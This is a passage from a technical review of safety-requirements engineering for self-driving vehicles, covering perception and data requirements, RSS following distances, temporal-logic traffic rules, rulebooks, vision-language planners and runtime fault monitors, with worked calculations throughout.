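Gauerhof and colleagues start from the requirement that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive that the detector must identify people on or near the crossing from 50 metres away and locate them to within 50 centimetres. They justify the distance by assuming that the car starts at 60 km/h and loses about 20 km/h per second while braking comfortably. Such a car stops in 3 seconds but needs only 25 metres, since 50 metres is how far it would travel in that time without braking. The mistake adds a safety margin. At a gentler 4 m/s², the limit that the EU sets for a normal stop in a minimal risk condition, the car would need 35 metres and have 0.9 seconds left to react.

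The researchers then trained a detector and tested it on JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian videos. The detector missed an average of 29% of people more than 50 pixels tall across its different settings. It missed 47% of people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, compared with 8% of those between 100 and 200 pixels tall with nothing in front of them. The requirement applies at 50 metres, where people look small, so the overall average understates how often this detector would miss people at that distance. The researchers could not test the limit of one miss in five frames because they had no complete processing chain to run the videos through.

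**AMLAS**, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a general process from the same university. It has six stages: defining the scope, writing requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers produce part of the safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate it on a detector for stop signs, with three requirements:

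- The detector must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- The chance of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% per frame.
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

The second requirement still allows a false stop sign about every 3 seconds if the camera takes 30 frames per second. This is tolerable only if a later component waits for several detections before braking the car. The requirement on the detector should therefore be written together with the rule for confirming its detections.

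Small changes in wording can also matter. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO's document on AI in vehicles to the same example. Where no sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, but someone could read it as allowing a false sign in up to 99% of them.

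AMLAS next converts the three requirements into one that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines recall, precision and the position of the detected boxes, which developers measure by how much each box overlaps the correct one. A detector can therefore make up for missed signs by reporting fewer false ones. Overlap is also a poor measure of distance error. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box, and the box is 10% too small in height and width. The overlap is 81% at any distance, but the sign appears 1.1 metres too far away at 10 metres, which is acceptable, and almost 9 metres too far away at 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to show that the chosen score satisfies all three original requirements. It would be safer to keep those requirements as separate tests and use the combined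 score only to compare models during training.

**Deriving the model's performance from the confirmation rule** avoids some of these problems. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Under the safety analysis, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. Given the aircraft's speed and braking and the pilot's reaction time, there is time for 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them. The chance of missing the sign in a single image can then be at most 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, at which the system would fail to confirm a sign about once in 20,000 operations.

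This derivation shows how the model's error rate depends on the rest of the system, but it treats the 12 images as independent. Suppose the sun is low in one approach out of ten. In those approaches the detector misses the sign in half of all images, and in the others it misses the sign in 5.6%. The average is still 10%, but the system fails to confirm the sign in 39% of low-sun approaches and therefore in almost 4% of all approaches, nearly 200 times the target. An engineer could apply the 10% limit to each lighting condition separately, as the York partial domains would require.

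### Which errors matter most

Every method so far counts each missed object equally within a given condition. But the York researchers point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may have no consequences, while missing one in the car's path could be fatal. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend assessing perception failures by the navigation failures they lead to.

Suppose two detectors each miss 20 out of 1,000 pedestrians, for a recall of 98%. Everyone detector A misses is walking away from the road. Detector B misses 5 such people and 15 who are about to cross in front of the car. To distinguish the detectors, engineers could count each dangerous miss as 50 ordinary ones, which gives detector A a score of 20 and detector B a score of 755. But they would have to justify the number 50, and detecting many people who are not in danger could still offset missing one who is. A separate recall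 requirement for people the car could hit avoids both problems.

Engineers must also define the car's path carefully. The planner chooses it partly from perception's output, so a perception error can change which objects seem relevant. For example, if the detector misses a parked lorry, the planner may choose a path through it that no longer passes the cyclist beside it, so the cyclist seems irrelevant. A test should therefore use the true positions of objects and consider every path the car could take before it stops.

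Relevance also affects which object classes the detector must distinguish. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) recommends starting with the behaviours the vehicle must perform and deriving the metrics for each component from them. The surroundings and the law then determine the labels. If cars must give way to ambulances with flashing lights, an ambulance needs a more specific label than "vehicle".

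Engineers must also decide how bad an image can get before they stop expecting a correct answer. One possible limit is human vision. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite researchers who compare a model's robustness to image changes with human perception. Hawkins similarly requires the stop-sign detector to be at least as capable in fog as a competent human driver. This fits the legal standard of a careful and competent driver, and developers don't have to make the detector find signs that no one could see.

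But a human limit is not enough by itself. A careful driver slows down when they can no longer see far ahead, so the car needs to recognise when its own view has become that poor. People and networks also fail on different images. A detector could outperform people in fog and still miss a person in an unusual costume in bright sunshine. The human limit is useful for deciding where the requirement may end, but it doesn't guarantee good performance in the conditions the requirement covers.

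### Requirements for training and test data

A requirement on a learned component also creates requirements on its data. AMLAS groups them under four headings. The data must be relevant to the intended use, complete enough to cover its conditions, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 such requirements for a car on British roads and compared them with the JAAD videos, which come from North America and Eastern Europe. The comparison revealed several gaps:

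| What the data must include | What the videos lacked |
|---|---|
| Crossings of British types | Any British location, including pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic |
| Pedestrians likely to use them | People with disabilities, people of different ethnicities, umbrellas and waterproof jackets |
| Conditions within the ODD | Fog and different positions of the sun |
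| Pedestrians up to 50 metres away | Enough distant people, since most were very close to the car |
| Effects of sensor faults | Any examples |

The researchers had expected a public data set to be inadequate. But without written requirements, a developer might have looked only at the miss rate and tried to improve the network, when the problem was images missing from the data set.

Complete coverage is hard to achieve. Hawkins lists six conditions for the stop-sign detector, including rain and fog at four levels each and sign damage at three, and the data must represent every viable combination. The six conditions give 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 classes of sign, but the whole data set has only about 52,000 images. Many combinations will not be viable, as the sun rarely dazzles a camera in thick fog, but even so, many of the rest could have hardly more than one image each.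 Hawkins describes filling the gaps by adding artificial fog, rain and glare to existing images. Someone must then check that the results look like real weather on the road.

Label errors limit how accurately developers can measure a model's performance. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with their earlier choices. Lane markings may be easier to label, but the lane detector needs a precision of 0.995. If the labels omit just 1% of real markings, a perfect detector's detections of those markings will count as false positives, and it will fail the test with a measured precision of 0.99. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore require each box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be no more than 10% larger than necessary.

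A balanced test set can overstate a detector's precision. Suppose that a detector finds 99% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of images without a sign. If half the test images contain a sign, its precision is 99%. If only one image in 100 does, as might happen on the road, it reports as many false signs as real ones and its precision is 50%. Balance is useful in training, where the model needs enough examples of rare signs, but Hawkins warns against balancing the verification data in the same way.

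### What perception must report when a sensor is lost

When mud covers the taxi's front camera, its pedestrian detection range falls from 60 to 15 metres. The planner can choose a safe speed only if it learns about the shorter range. If perception simply sends a list of detected pedestrians, the list may be empty because the street is empty or because the camera is blind. An interface for resilience therefore needs more than a list of objects. Some illustrative requirements are:

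- Within 0.5 seconds of losing a camera, perception must report which area it can no longer see.
- For every direction, it must report the distance up to which it still meets its recall requirement.
- It must mark an area that no working sensor covers as unknown, and never as free.
- If it extrapolates an object's position, it must report how long ago a sensor last detected the object.

The lane-centring case includes a limit of this kind. The lane tracker must stop extrapolating after 0.94 seconds without markings, but the published requirements do not specify what it should then send to the steering controller. If it kept sending its last estimate, the controller would receive no indication that the markings were missing. An explicit "lane position unknown" message would allow the car to begin its fallback.

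Hawkins places a check before the detector. It can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, or that show camera damage, and each rejection can trigger a safe state for the vehicle. This protects the detector from images outside its requirements, but the rejection threshold also affects how often the service stops. If the check rejected one image in 1,000 at random and each rejection stopped the car, a camera running at 30 frames a second would cause a stop about every 33 seconds. The requirement should therefore depend on how many images the check rejects in a row.

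The reported range must also be correct. A network that combines several sensors may never have received a blank camera image in training, so its behaviour with one camera missing is hard to predict. Gauerhof and colleagues require the detector to maintain its required performance under defined failures, and the training data to include the effects of those failures. One example is lens scratches, which every camera acquires with age. They found neither suitable test images nor a validated model of such wear, so they could not assess whether their detector met the requirement.

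Commercial designs are starting to include reporting on the system's own state. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites the robotaxi company Zoox, whose "robot monitor" maintains an overall assessment of the vehicle's health. It also describes capability graphs, in which engineers record what each driving capability depends on. For a robotaxi, such a graph would link the front camera to the pedestrian detection range, and that range to the highest safe speed. The perception contracts in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) are a more formal method. They set bounds on what perception may output for each true state of the car.

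### What practitioners find hard

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. The most common topic, which 17 of the 19 discussed, was how to break requirements down. Several could derive a rough accuracy for perception from the needs of the vehicle, but it was difficult to derive requirements for the data and its labels from that accuracy. One participant explained that the requirement passes through several teams and that "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

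Some participants doubted that the traditional approach can work at all. One expected to start with a few obvious requirements and discover the rest through road testing. This may be realistic, but engineers who write requirements after seeing how the system behaves may describe its current behaviour rather than safe behaviour. The fixed points in the York chain, such as lane width, do not depend on how well the model performs.

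Other complaints concerned the required numbers. One participant asked whether perfect recall would be good enough if precision were only 50%. For the stop-sign detector, that depends on how many detections the car needs before it brakes, so engineers cannot answer the question by looking at the model alone. Another said that customers sometimes send precise requirements with data that make those requirements impossible to meet. A third described using several sensors and algorithms that were unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian, so that the requirement for each could be less strict. As with the camera and lidar in heavy rain, this works only if engineers also limit how often the components fail together.

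The study can show which problems occur, but not how common they are in the industry, because the researchers found participants mainly through an open call to Swedish car companies and their own contacts. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, a longer account of the same interviews by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, adds that companies track key performance figures over catalogues of driving scenarios, and that evolving standards are costly to meet.

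More recent interviews suggest that keeping requirements up to date is as difficult as writing them. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They use "requirements debt" to mean incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that accumulate and cause more work later. For example, a company may replace a camera with one that has a wider view but keep the old calibration requirements. Or it may train a detector to predict where people will walk without specifying how accurate the predictions must be, which leaves the team with no criterion for testing a function that the planner already relies on.

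Retraining creates this debt especially quickly, because one training run can change the behaviour of the whole model. An engineer at Cruise, a robotaxi developer, described the main requirement as ensuring that any loss of performance "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". That can be a sensible rule for choosing between two models, but as a safety requirement it would allow a new version to detect fewer pedestrians on rainy nights in exchange for more on sunny days. If each partial domain has its own minimum performance, a new version may get worse in that domain only until it reaches the minimum.

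Saeeda and Abraham recommend a register of overdue checks and updates, and version control that links each requirement to its data and model. They did not measure whether these steps reduce errors on the road, but the lane-centring case shows why the links are useful. If a developer fits a camera that takes 50 frames a second instead of 100, the 143-frame limit lasts 2.9 seconds, and the car can travel 89 metres with a wrong position instead of 44. The model could still pass every accuracy, recall and precision test.

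## Writing requirements for prediction and planning

Planning requirements are easier to state than perception requirements because they can refer to distances, speeds and lanes. "Stay at least 25 metres behind the car ahead" has an exact meaning, and a few lines of code can check it. But whether 25 metres is enough depends on what the car ahead does next, which no sensor can measure, so the requirement rests on an assumption about what its driver will do.

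Planning is also harder to test offline than perception. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that engineers can check perception against large sets of labelled recordings, but that other drivers respond to what a planner does. If a new planner brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the driver behind would react differently, and the rest of the recording no longer applies.

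### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model developed by three researchers at Mobileye, which sells driving technology. It requires that a car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not require the car to stay out of every crash, because no car can guarantee that. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot escape if the vehicles around it close in, and it could avoid such positions only by not driving. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

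For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars driving in the same direction is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

If the result is negative, the gap counts as zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Smallest safe gap, from the front of the following car to the rear of the car ahead | To be calculated |
| *v* | Speed of the following car | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) |
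| *u* | Speed of the car ahead | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) |
| *ρ* | Response time of the following car | 0.5 s or 1.0 s |
| *a* | Strongest acceleration of the following car during its response time | 3 m/s² |
| *b* | Weakest braking of the following car after its response time | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Strongest braking expected of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it responds, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the gap is:

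6.94 + 0.38 + 29.60 − 12.06 ≈ 24.9 metres

With 1.0 seconds, it is:

13.89 + 1.50 + 35.65 − 12.06 ≈ 39.0 metres

The planned gap therefore limits how long perception may take. If a taxi follows at 25 metres, everything from the camera image to the first braking must happen within half a second. If planning takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.15, perception has 0.25 seconds, or seven images at 30 images a second. A developer who wants five more images to confirm that the car ahead is braking must increase the gap by 4.6 metres. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives an example requirement that perception must correctly classify another road user within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar. If noticing the braking also took one second, even a 39-metre gap would be too short,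 because planning and the brakes would add their own delays.

If the planner never accelerates when the gap is close to the limit, *a* is zero and the 0.5-second gap falls to 19 metres.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The car can check the condition from present values alone, such as the gap. The response here is to brake at *b* or harder once the response time is over. If the condition holds when the response begins, no collision can follow. The proof is short because the engineer only has to check two moments. The car ahead brakes harder, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same result with a computer theorem prover and carries the proof over to executable code.

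When several cars are nearby, the planner calculates the response to each one separately and applies the strictest acceleration limit. This keeps the calculation simple, but it works only because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it while braking for one in front.

The proof holds only if the car ahead brakes no harder than *B*. If it brakes at 10 m/s² and the taxi is 24.9 metres behind, the taxi needs another 2.4 metres in the worst case and hits the stopped car at about 16 km/h, unless it brakes harder than its minimum. Engineers could make *B* larger, but an infinite value would mean assuming that every moving car could stop instantly, which would require a gap of 37 metres instead of 25. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameters. With an example set that Hasuo cites, including a response time of 0.3 seconds, the same two cars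 need a gap of only 18 metres.

A fault in the taxi can change the parameters too. If worn brakes reduce *b* from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows from 25 to 35 metres. A requirement for a degraded mode should therefore specify which parameters the planner must update, and how soon.

### What a planner may assume about others

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider in a set of scenarios. These assumptions cover only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. In IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the working group asks whether developers should expect others to jump sideways into the road suddenly, or expect only behaviour that experience makes foreseeable.

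A calculation shows why the limit is necessary. Suppose a taxi must be ready for anyone on the pavement to step out at 1.4 metres per second. A person standing 1 metre from its path could be in front of it in 0.7 seconds, so the taxi must always be able either to stop before reaching that person or to get past within 0.7 seconds. With the half-second response and 5 m/s² braking of the earlier examples, it can do this only below 8 km/h. If the person stands 2 metres away, it must stay below 33 km/h. A taxi that always allowed for anyone stepping out would have to crawl along every busy street, so engineers have to decide where stepping out is foreseeable, for example at a crossing or beside a child with a ball.

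The standard provides a method rather than a table of ready-made numbers. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used this method to express the behaviour of other road users as kinematic bounds, or limits on quantities such as speed and acceleration. A companion guide, described in IEEE (2024), covers how to find values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and validate the choice.

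IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, states that errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope and that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, under the RSS formula, if perception overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 2 metres per second, the planner will accept a gap of 21 metres when it needs 25. An engineer can avoid this by adding a margin for the largest permitted speed error. That error limit then becomes a requirement on perception.

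### Traffic law in temporal logic

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that the RSS rules have no legal basis. No legislature wrote the rules, which Mobileye's researchers describe as an interpretation of the "duty of care" in civil law. Another approach is to translate traffic law into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did this for German motorways. They extracted each rule from statutes and court decisions, restated it precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, defined the terms and only then wrote the formula. For the duty to keep a safe distance, the formula in simplified form is:

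**G**(same lane ∧ other car ahead ∧ ¬**O**₍₀₋₃ ₛ₎(cut-in begins) ⇒ safe distance)

**G** means "at every moment", and **O** with its subscript means "at some moment in the last 3 seconds". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "implies". The formula means that the gap must be at least the safe distance whenever another car is ahead in the same lane and did not begin cutting in during the last 3 seconds.

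Without the exception, any driver could put the automated car in breach by cutting in. The exception also gives the car time to brake gently. If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead of the taxi in the RSS example, at the same 50 km/h, the taxi can restore the required gap within 3 seconds by braking at only 0.6 m/s², because that gap shrinks as the taxi slows.

How strict a formula is depends on how its terms are defined. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the following car can brake at 10 m/s² after 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, this gives a safe distance of 4.6 metres, less than a fifth of the distance in the RSS example. Both rules prohibit hitting a car that brakes suddenly, but the smaller gap is safe only if the following car can and will make a full emergency stop.

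Of more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on German motorways, only 63% kept the safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed limit and 37% obeyed every rule evaluated. Each recording lasted only seconds, so the share of drivers who obey the rules for a whole trip is presumably lower. A planner that learns by imitating such drivers will also learn their violations, unless its developers filter the data or add the rules separately.

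Literal translation can also prohibit safe actions. One formula prohibits standing still on the carriageway, ramp or shoulder, except in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle. A taxi that stops on the shoulder after a sensor failure would violate it, even though stopping there may be the safest way to reach a minimal risk condition. Engineers could add exceptions for breakdowns, debris, ambulances and police instructions, but they can't list every combination in advance.

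### Ranking duties that conflict

A rulebook ranks driving rules by priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives a possible outcome a score of zero if the outcome complies, and a higher score the worse the violation. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the greatest excess speed. This lets the planner keep an unavoidable violation small.

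One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one. Crossing a double line to avoid a collision is therefore acceptable when the collision rule ranks higher. Engineers can also leave two rules unranked, which gives the planner freedom where the order doesn't matter.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, work through the case of a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, progress second and staying in the lane third. They sort each violation into a few bands and combine the bands into a single number:

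| Path | Collision (× 32) | Lack of progress (× 4) | Leaving the lane (× 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The multipliers are large enough that no combination of lower-ranked violations can outweigh one step in a higher-ranked rule. The bands keep trivial differences from deciding the result. Without them, a plan that exceeds the speed limit by 0.5 km/h would beat one that exceeds it by 1 km/h, no matter how much worse the first plan was on every lower-ranked rule.

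If staying in the lane ranked above progress, the planner would choose the fourth path and the taxi would wait behind the broken-down vehicle. The order of these two rules determines whether the service recovers by itself, so it belongs in the resilience requirements as well as the safety requirements.

Halder's group recommends that a safety operator or an automated check approve any deliberate violation, and that the car otherwise carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre. This is sensible for a single broken-down car, but if a flood blocks lanes across a city, hundreds of taxis may request approval from the same few people, as they did when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark. The requirement should therefore specify which violations the car may approve itself, and where it must wait if nobody answers.

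Rankings can also encode contestable moral choices. In one of Censi's examples, a car can either hit an obstacle in its lane or swerve into an oncoming car. If the rulebook puts avoiding crashes the car would cause ahead of avoiding crashes caused by others, the car stays in its lane. This protects the oncoming driver and follows the logic of RSS, but if the obstacle were a pedestrian who had stepped out carelessly, the same ranking could make the car kill the pedestrian to avoid a collision that would only damage a bumper. Censi and colleagues think national regulations should ideally set the priorities after public debate.

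*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such rankings match human judgment. It formalised 19 driving rules, arranged them in ranked groups, and compared the rulebook's choices between pairs of paths with people's preferences in 92 scenarios. The two agreed in 81% of cases, nearly as often as the typical individual agreed with the majority (about 84%). Adjusting the ranking to each scenario raised the rulebook's agreement to about 86%. When several pedestrians came close to the car, for instance, the default ranking favoured swerving away, but most people wanted the car to hold its course.

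The comparison left out the progress rule because the data did not support it, so it provides no evidence on when a taxi should break a rule to keep moving. Small changes in wording also affected the results. Requiring only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road changed 69 preferences.

### Measuring against a reference driver

Reference-driver models have a narrower use, which is to judge whether a careful person would have avoided a particular collision. In UN Regulation 157, the earlier rule for motorways, the reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk after another car noticeably starts to cut in, takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s².

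Suppose an automated car is driving at 100 km/h and another cuts in at 80 km/h. The gap closes by 6.4 metres before the reference driver brakes and by about 2 metres afterwards, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. The automated car should therefore avoid the collision if the gap was 12 metres when the cut-in became noticeable, but with a gap of 5 metres the collision counts as unpreventable under the model.

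Waymo uses a model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model's response time depends on when the situation departs from what such a driver would have expected. This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, who sometimes looks away.

Both models help most when somebody else creates the danger and the automated car must react. They are less useful for judging whether the car should have been there. For example, the Waymo taxi's mistake was to edge towards a gap beside patrol cars, not to brake too late. RSS and the rulebooks can cover more of this behaviour because they also limit what the car may do before a conflict begins.

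### When the forecast is wrong

A planner usually relies on a learned forecast of where other road users will go. RSS suggests a way to limit the damage when the forecast is wrong. An invented requirement might read: "Whatever the forecast, the taxi must remain able to avoid a collision if other road users do anything within the assumed bounds." The forecast can then make the taxi more cautious than the bounds require, but never less. Even if the model gives a 99.9% probability that the car ahead will keep its speed, the taxi must keep its 25-metre gap.

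**Several futures may be plausible at once.** Suppose a person stands at a crossing, and the forecast gives an 80% chance that they will wait and a 20% chance that they will step out. A planner that considers only the most likely future will drive on. A better requirement is for the taxi to keep open a plan that is safe in both futures until it can tell which one is happening. At 50 km/h the taxi needs 26 metres to stop, so it must decide whether to brake at least that far from the crossing. If it has already slowed to 30 km/h, it needs only 11 metres and can watch the person for longer.

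Forecast accuracy needs a separate requirement for each outcome. If 20 of 1,000 people at the kerb step out, a model that always predicts "waits" is right 98% of the time but misses all 20. Engineers should therefore require a minimum recall for people who step out. They should also require calibrated probabilities, so that people given a 20% chance of stepping out do so about one time in five, on rainy nights as well as sunny days.

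The taxi's own behaviour also affects the forecast. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, notes that a car that slows near a crossing may encourage a pedestrian to cross. The method therefore gives each plan its own distribution of possible responses and scores each rule by a chosen measure of risk. The choice of measure can reverse a decision, as in this invented comparison of how far two plans intrude on the required distance from a cyclist:

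| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible intrusion | 100 cm in 2% of futures, otherwise none | 5 cm in 50% of futures, otherwise none |
| Average over all futures | 2 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Average over the worst tenth | 20 cm | 5 cm |

Plan A is better on average, but plan B avoids the dangerous case. For rules that protect people, engineers should require a measure based on the worst cases. Wongpiromsarn also gives each rule a threshold below which every plan counts as compliant, so that the planner can use less important rules, such as comfort, to choose among the safe plans. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extends the approach from comparing plans to controlling the vehicle.

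**An officer may overrule the traffic lights.** If an officer waves cross traffic through a red light, a model that relies on the lights will wrongly predict that those cars will stop. Once the taxi detects someone directing traffic, it should therefore stop using the lights to predict what anyone else at the intersection will do. Ranking the officer above the light is simple, but the taxi must first determine who the person is and whom they are addressing.

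The two possible mistakes differ in severity. A taxi that obeys a stop signal from someone with no authority usually loses a little time, but one that obeys a passer-by waving it through a red light may drive into cross traffic. A requirement could therefore, for example, make the taxi stop for anyone who clearly signals it to, but proceed against a red light only if a remote assistant confirms or the taxi has identified the person signalling as an officer. Pranksters could use the stopping rule to hold up a taxi, so the rule needs a time limit after which a remote assistant checks the situation. Such rules already matter in practice, since Waymo's November recall covered manually controlled intersections.

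### Requirements for end-to-end and vision-language models

Most requirements in this section can apply even to a pure end-to-end model that exposes no intermediate outputs. RSS does not depend on how a developer implements the planner, so the 25-metre following distance applies whether a person, a program or a neural network is driving. Censi and colleagues deliberately defined rulebooks over outcomes that an observer can measure rather than over a system's internal states.

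However, engineers can no longer divide such a requirement among components. They can require the complete model to brake within 0.5 seconds but can't reserve 0.25 seconds of that for perception. If the model takes 0.8 seconds, they can narrow down the cause by changing one thing in a simulated scene, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and checking whether the path changes.

Some developers build safety terms into the model itself. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) describes two such models, UniAD, which adjusts its path to avoid occupied areas, and VAD, which includes constraints on planning. According to the paper, such models still commit violations, even in situations they encountered in training. A term in the training objective makes violations less likely but, unlike the RSS proof, does not rule them out.

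Waymo's published designs of 2025 and 2026 allow engineers to set requirements at more points, because the vision-language model supplies hints rather than controlling the car directly. Engineers could require that the car meet every safety requirement without hints, that hints may make the car more cautious but never relax a limit, and that the planner discard hints older than a set time. If a hint takes 2 seconds to arrive, a taxi at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

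A language model can also explain its decision in words, but engineers should be careful about accepting the explanation as evidence. "Slowing for the cyclist" does not prove that the cyclist caused the braking. Engineers could test this by removing the cyclist from the scene. If the car still slows down, the explanation was wrong.

**Rule-based checks on the output** are another option. A small, separate program rejects any path that breaks a rule. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could get to within a given time, to decisions made by a large language model. The main argument for such checks is that they stay the same when developers retrain the model, and that engineers can verify a short program far more thoroughly than a network. The checks also have some experimental support. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites work in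 which ranked rule catalogues substantially reduced violations in simulation, and Argus, a monitor that can take over from the model, prevented 64% of violations in simulated tests.

The most serious objection is that the check needs the positions of other road users. If it gets them from the model it is checking, it will also miss any pedestrian the model has missed. Suppose a model plans a path into a pedestrian once in a million encounters, and the check catches 99% of dangerous paths when it has the pedestrian's position. If the check's information were fully independent of the model's, a dangerous path would get through in one encounter in 100 million. If half of the dangerous paths arise because neither the model nor the check has detected the pedestrian, the rate rises to about one in 2 million. A useful check therefore needs its own sensing, with its own perception requirements, and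 developers lose some of the simplicity they wanted from an end-to-end design.

Fixed rules can also reject good driving. A check that prohibits crossing a double line would trap the taxi behind the broken-down vehicle. As Elluswamy remarked, human values are difficult to codify, and the 19 rules in ScenicRules still failed to match people's judgments in about one comparison in five. It seems best to limit veto power to a few rules with clear physical meaning, such as the RSS distance, and to use the full rulebook for training and for evaluating the model afterwards.

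Hasuo notes that proper responses can be harsh, so even a good veto has a drawback. Suppose a planner produces 10 paths a second and the check wrongly rejects one in 100,000. Each taxi would brake for no reason every 2.8 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 10 hours a day, would do so 3,600 times a day. Some of those stops would happen in front of a driver following too closely. The check therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as on missed dangers.

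## Writing requirements for fault detection, fallback and recovery

The check on planned paths needs limits on both missed dangers and false alarms, and so does every other mechanism that can interrupt a trip. An alarm only starts the response. The vehicle must then decide whether to act, reduce its capabilities, stop or continue, and eventually return to normal service. For the taxi with the muddy camera, invented requirements for these steps might be:

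| Step | Quantity to specify | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Missed alarms, false alarms and detection time | Detect 99% of blocked lenses within 0.5 seconds, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours |
| Decide | Time limit | Choose a response within 0.2 seconds of the alarm |
| Degrade | Remaining capability | Drive no faster than the remaining sight allows |
| Stop or continue | Permitted stopping places and time to reach one | If the safe speed falls below 20 km/h, leave the traffic lanes within 60 seconds |
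| Recover | Conditions for return | Resume normal speed once the lens has been clear for 10 seconds, at most twice per trip |

Under the first requirement, a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 10 hours a day could have 10 false alarms a day. A blocked lens is fairly easy to detect, but monitors for a learned component's own mistakes perform much worse.

### Noticing a problem

A runtime monitor is a separate check that raises an alarm when inputs, outputs or planned motion look unsafe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring sensor data, context, data flow, and the model's response time and outputs, because no single check covers them all.

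An out-of-distribution monitor compares new inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. This could help during a city's first snowfall. However, an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output, and the model can also make mistakes on familiar inputs. For example, a detector may recognise a bus in an unusual colour but miss an ordinary pedestrian in shadow.

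Monitors also take time to raise an alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a monitor for forecasts of where other vehicles will go. The monitor took 8.2 time steps to detect a change with full information about the new conditions, and 12.4 with none. At an assumed 10 steps a second, a taxi at 50 km/h would travel 11 to 17 metres in that time.

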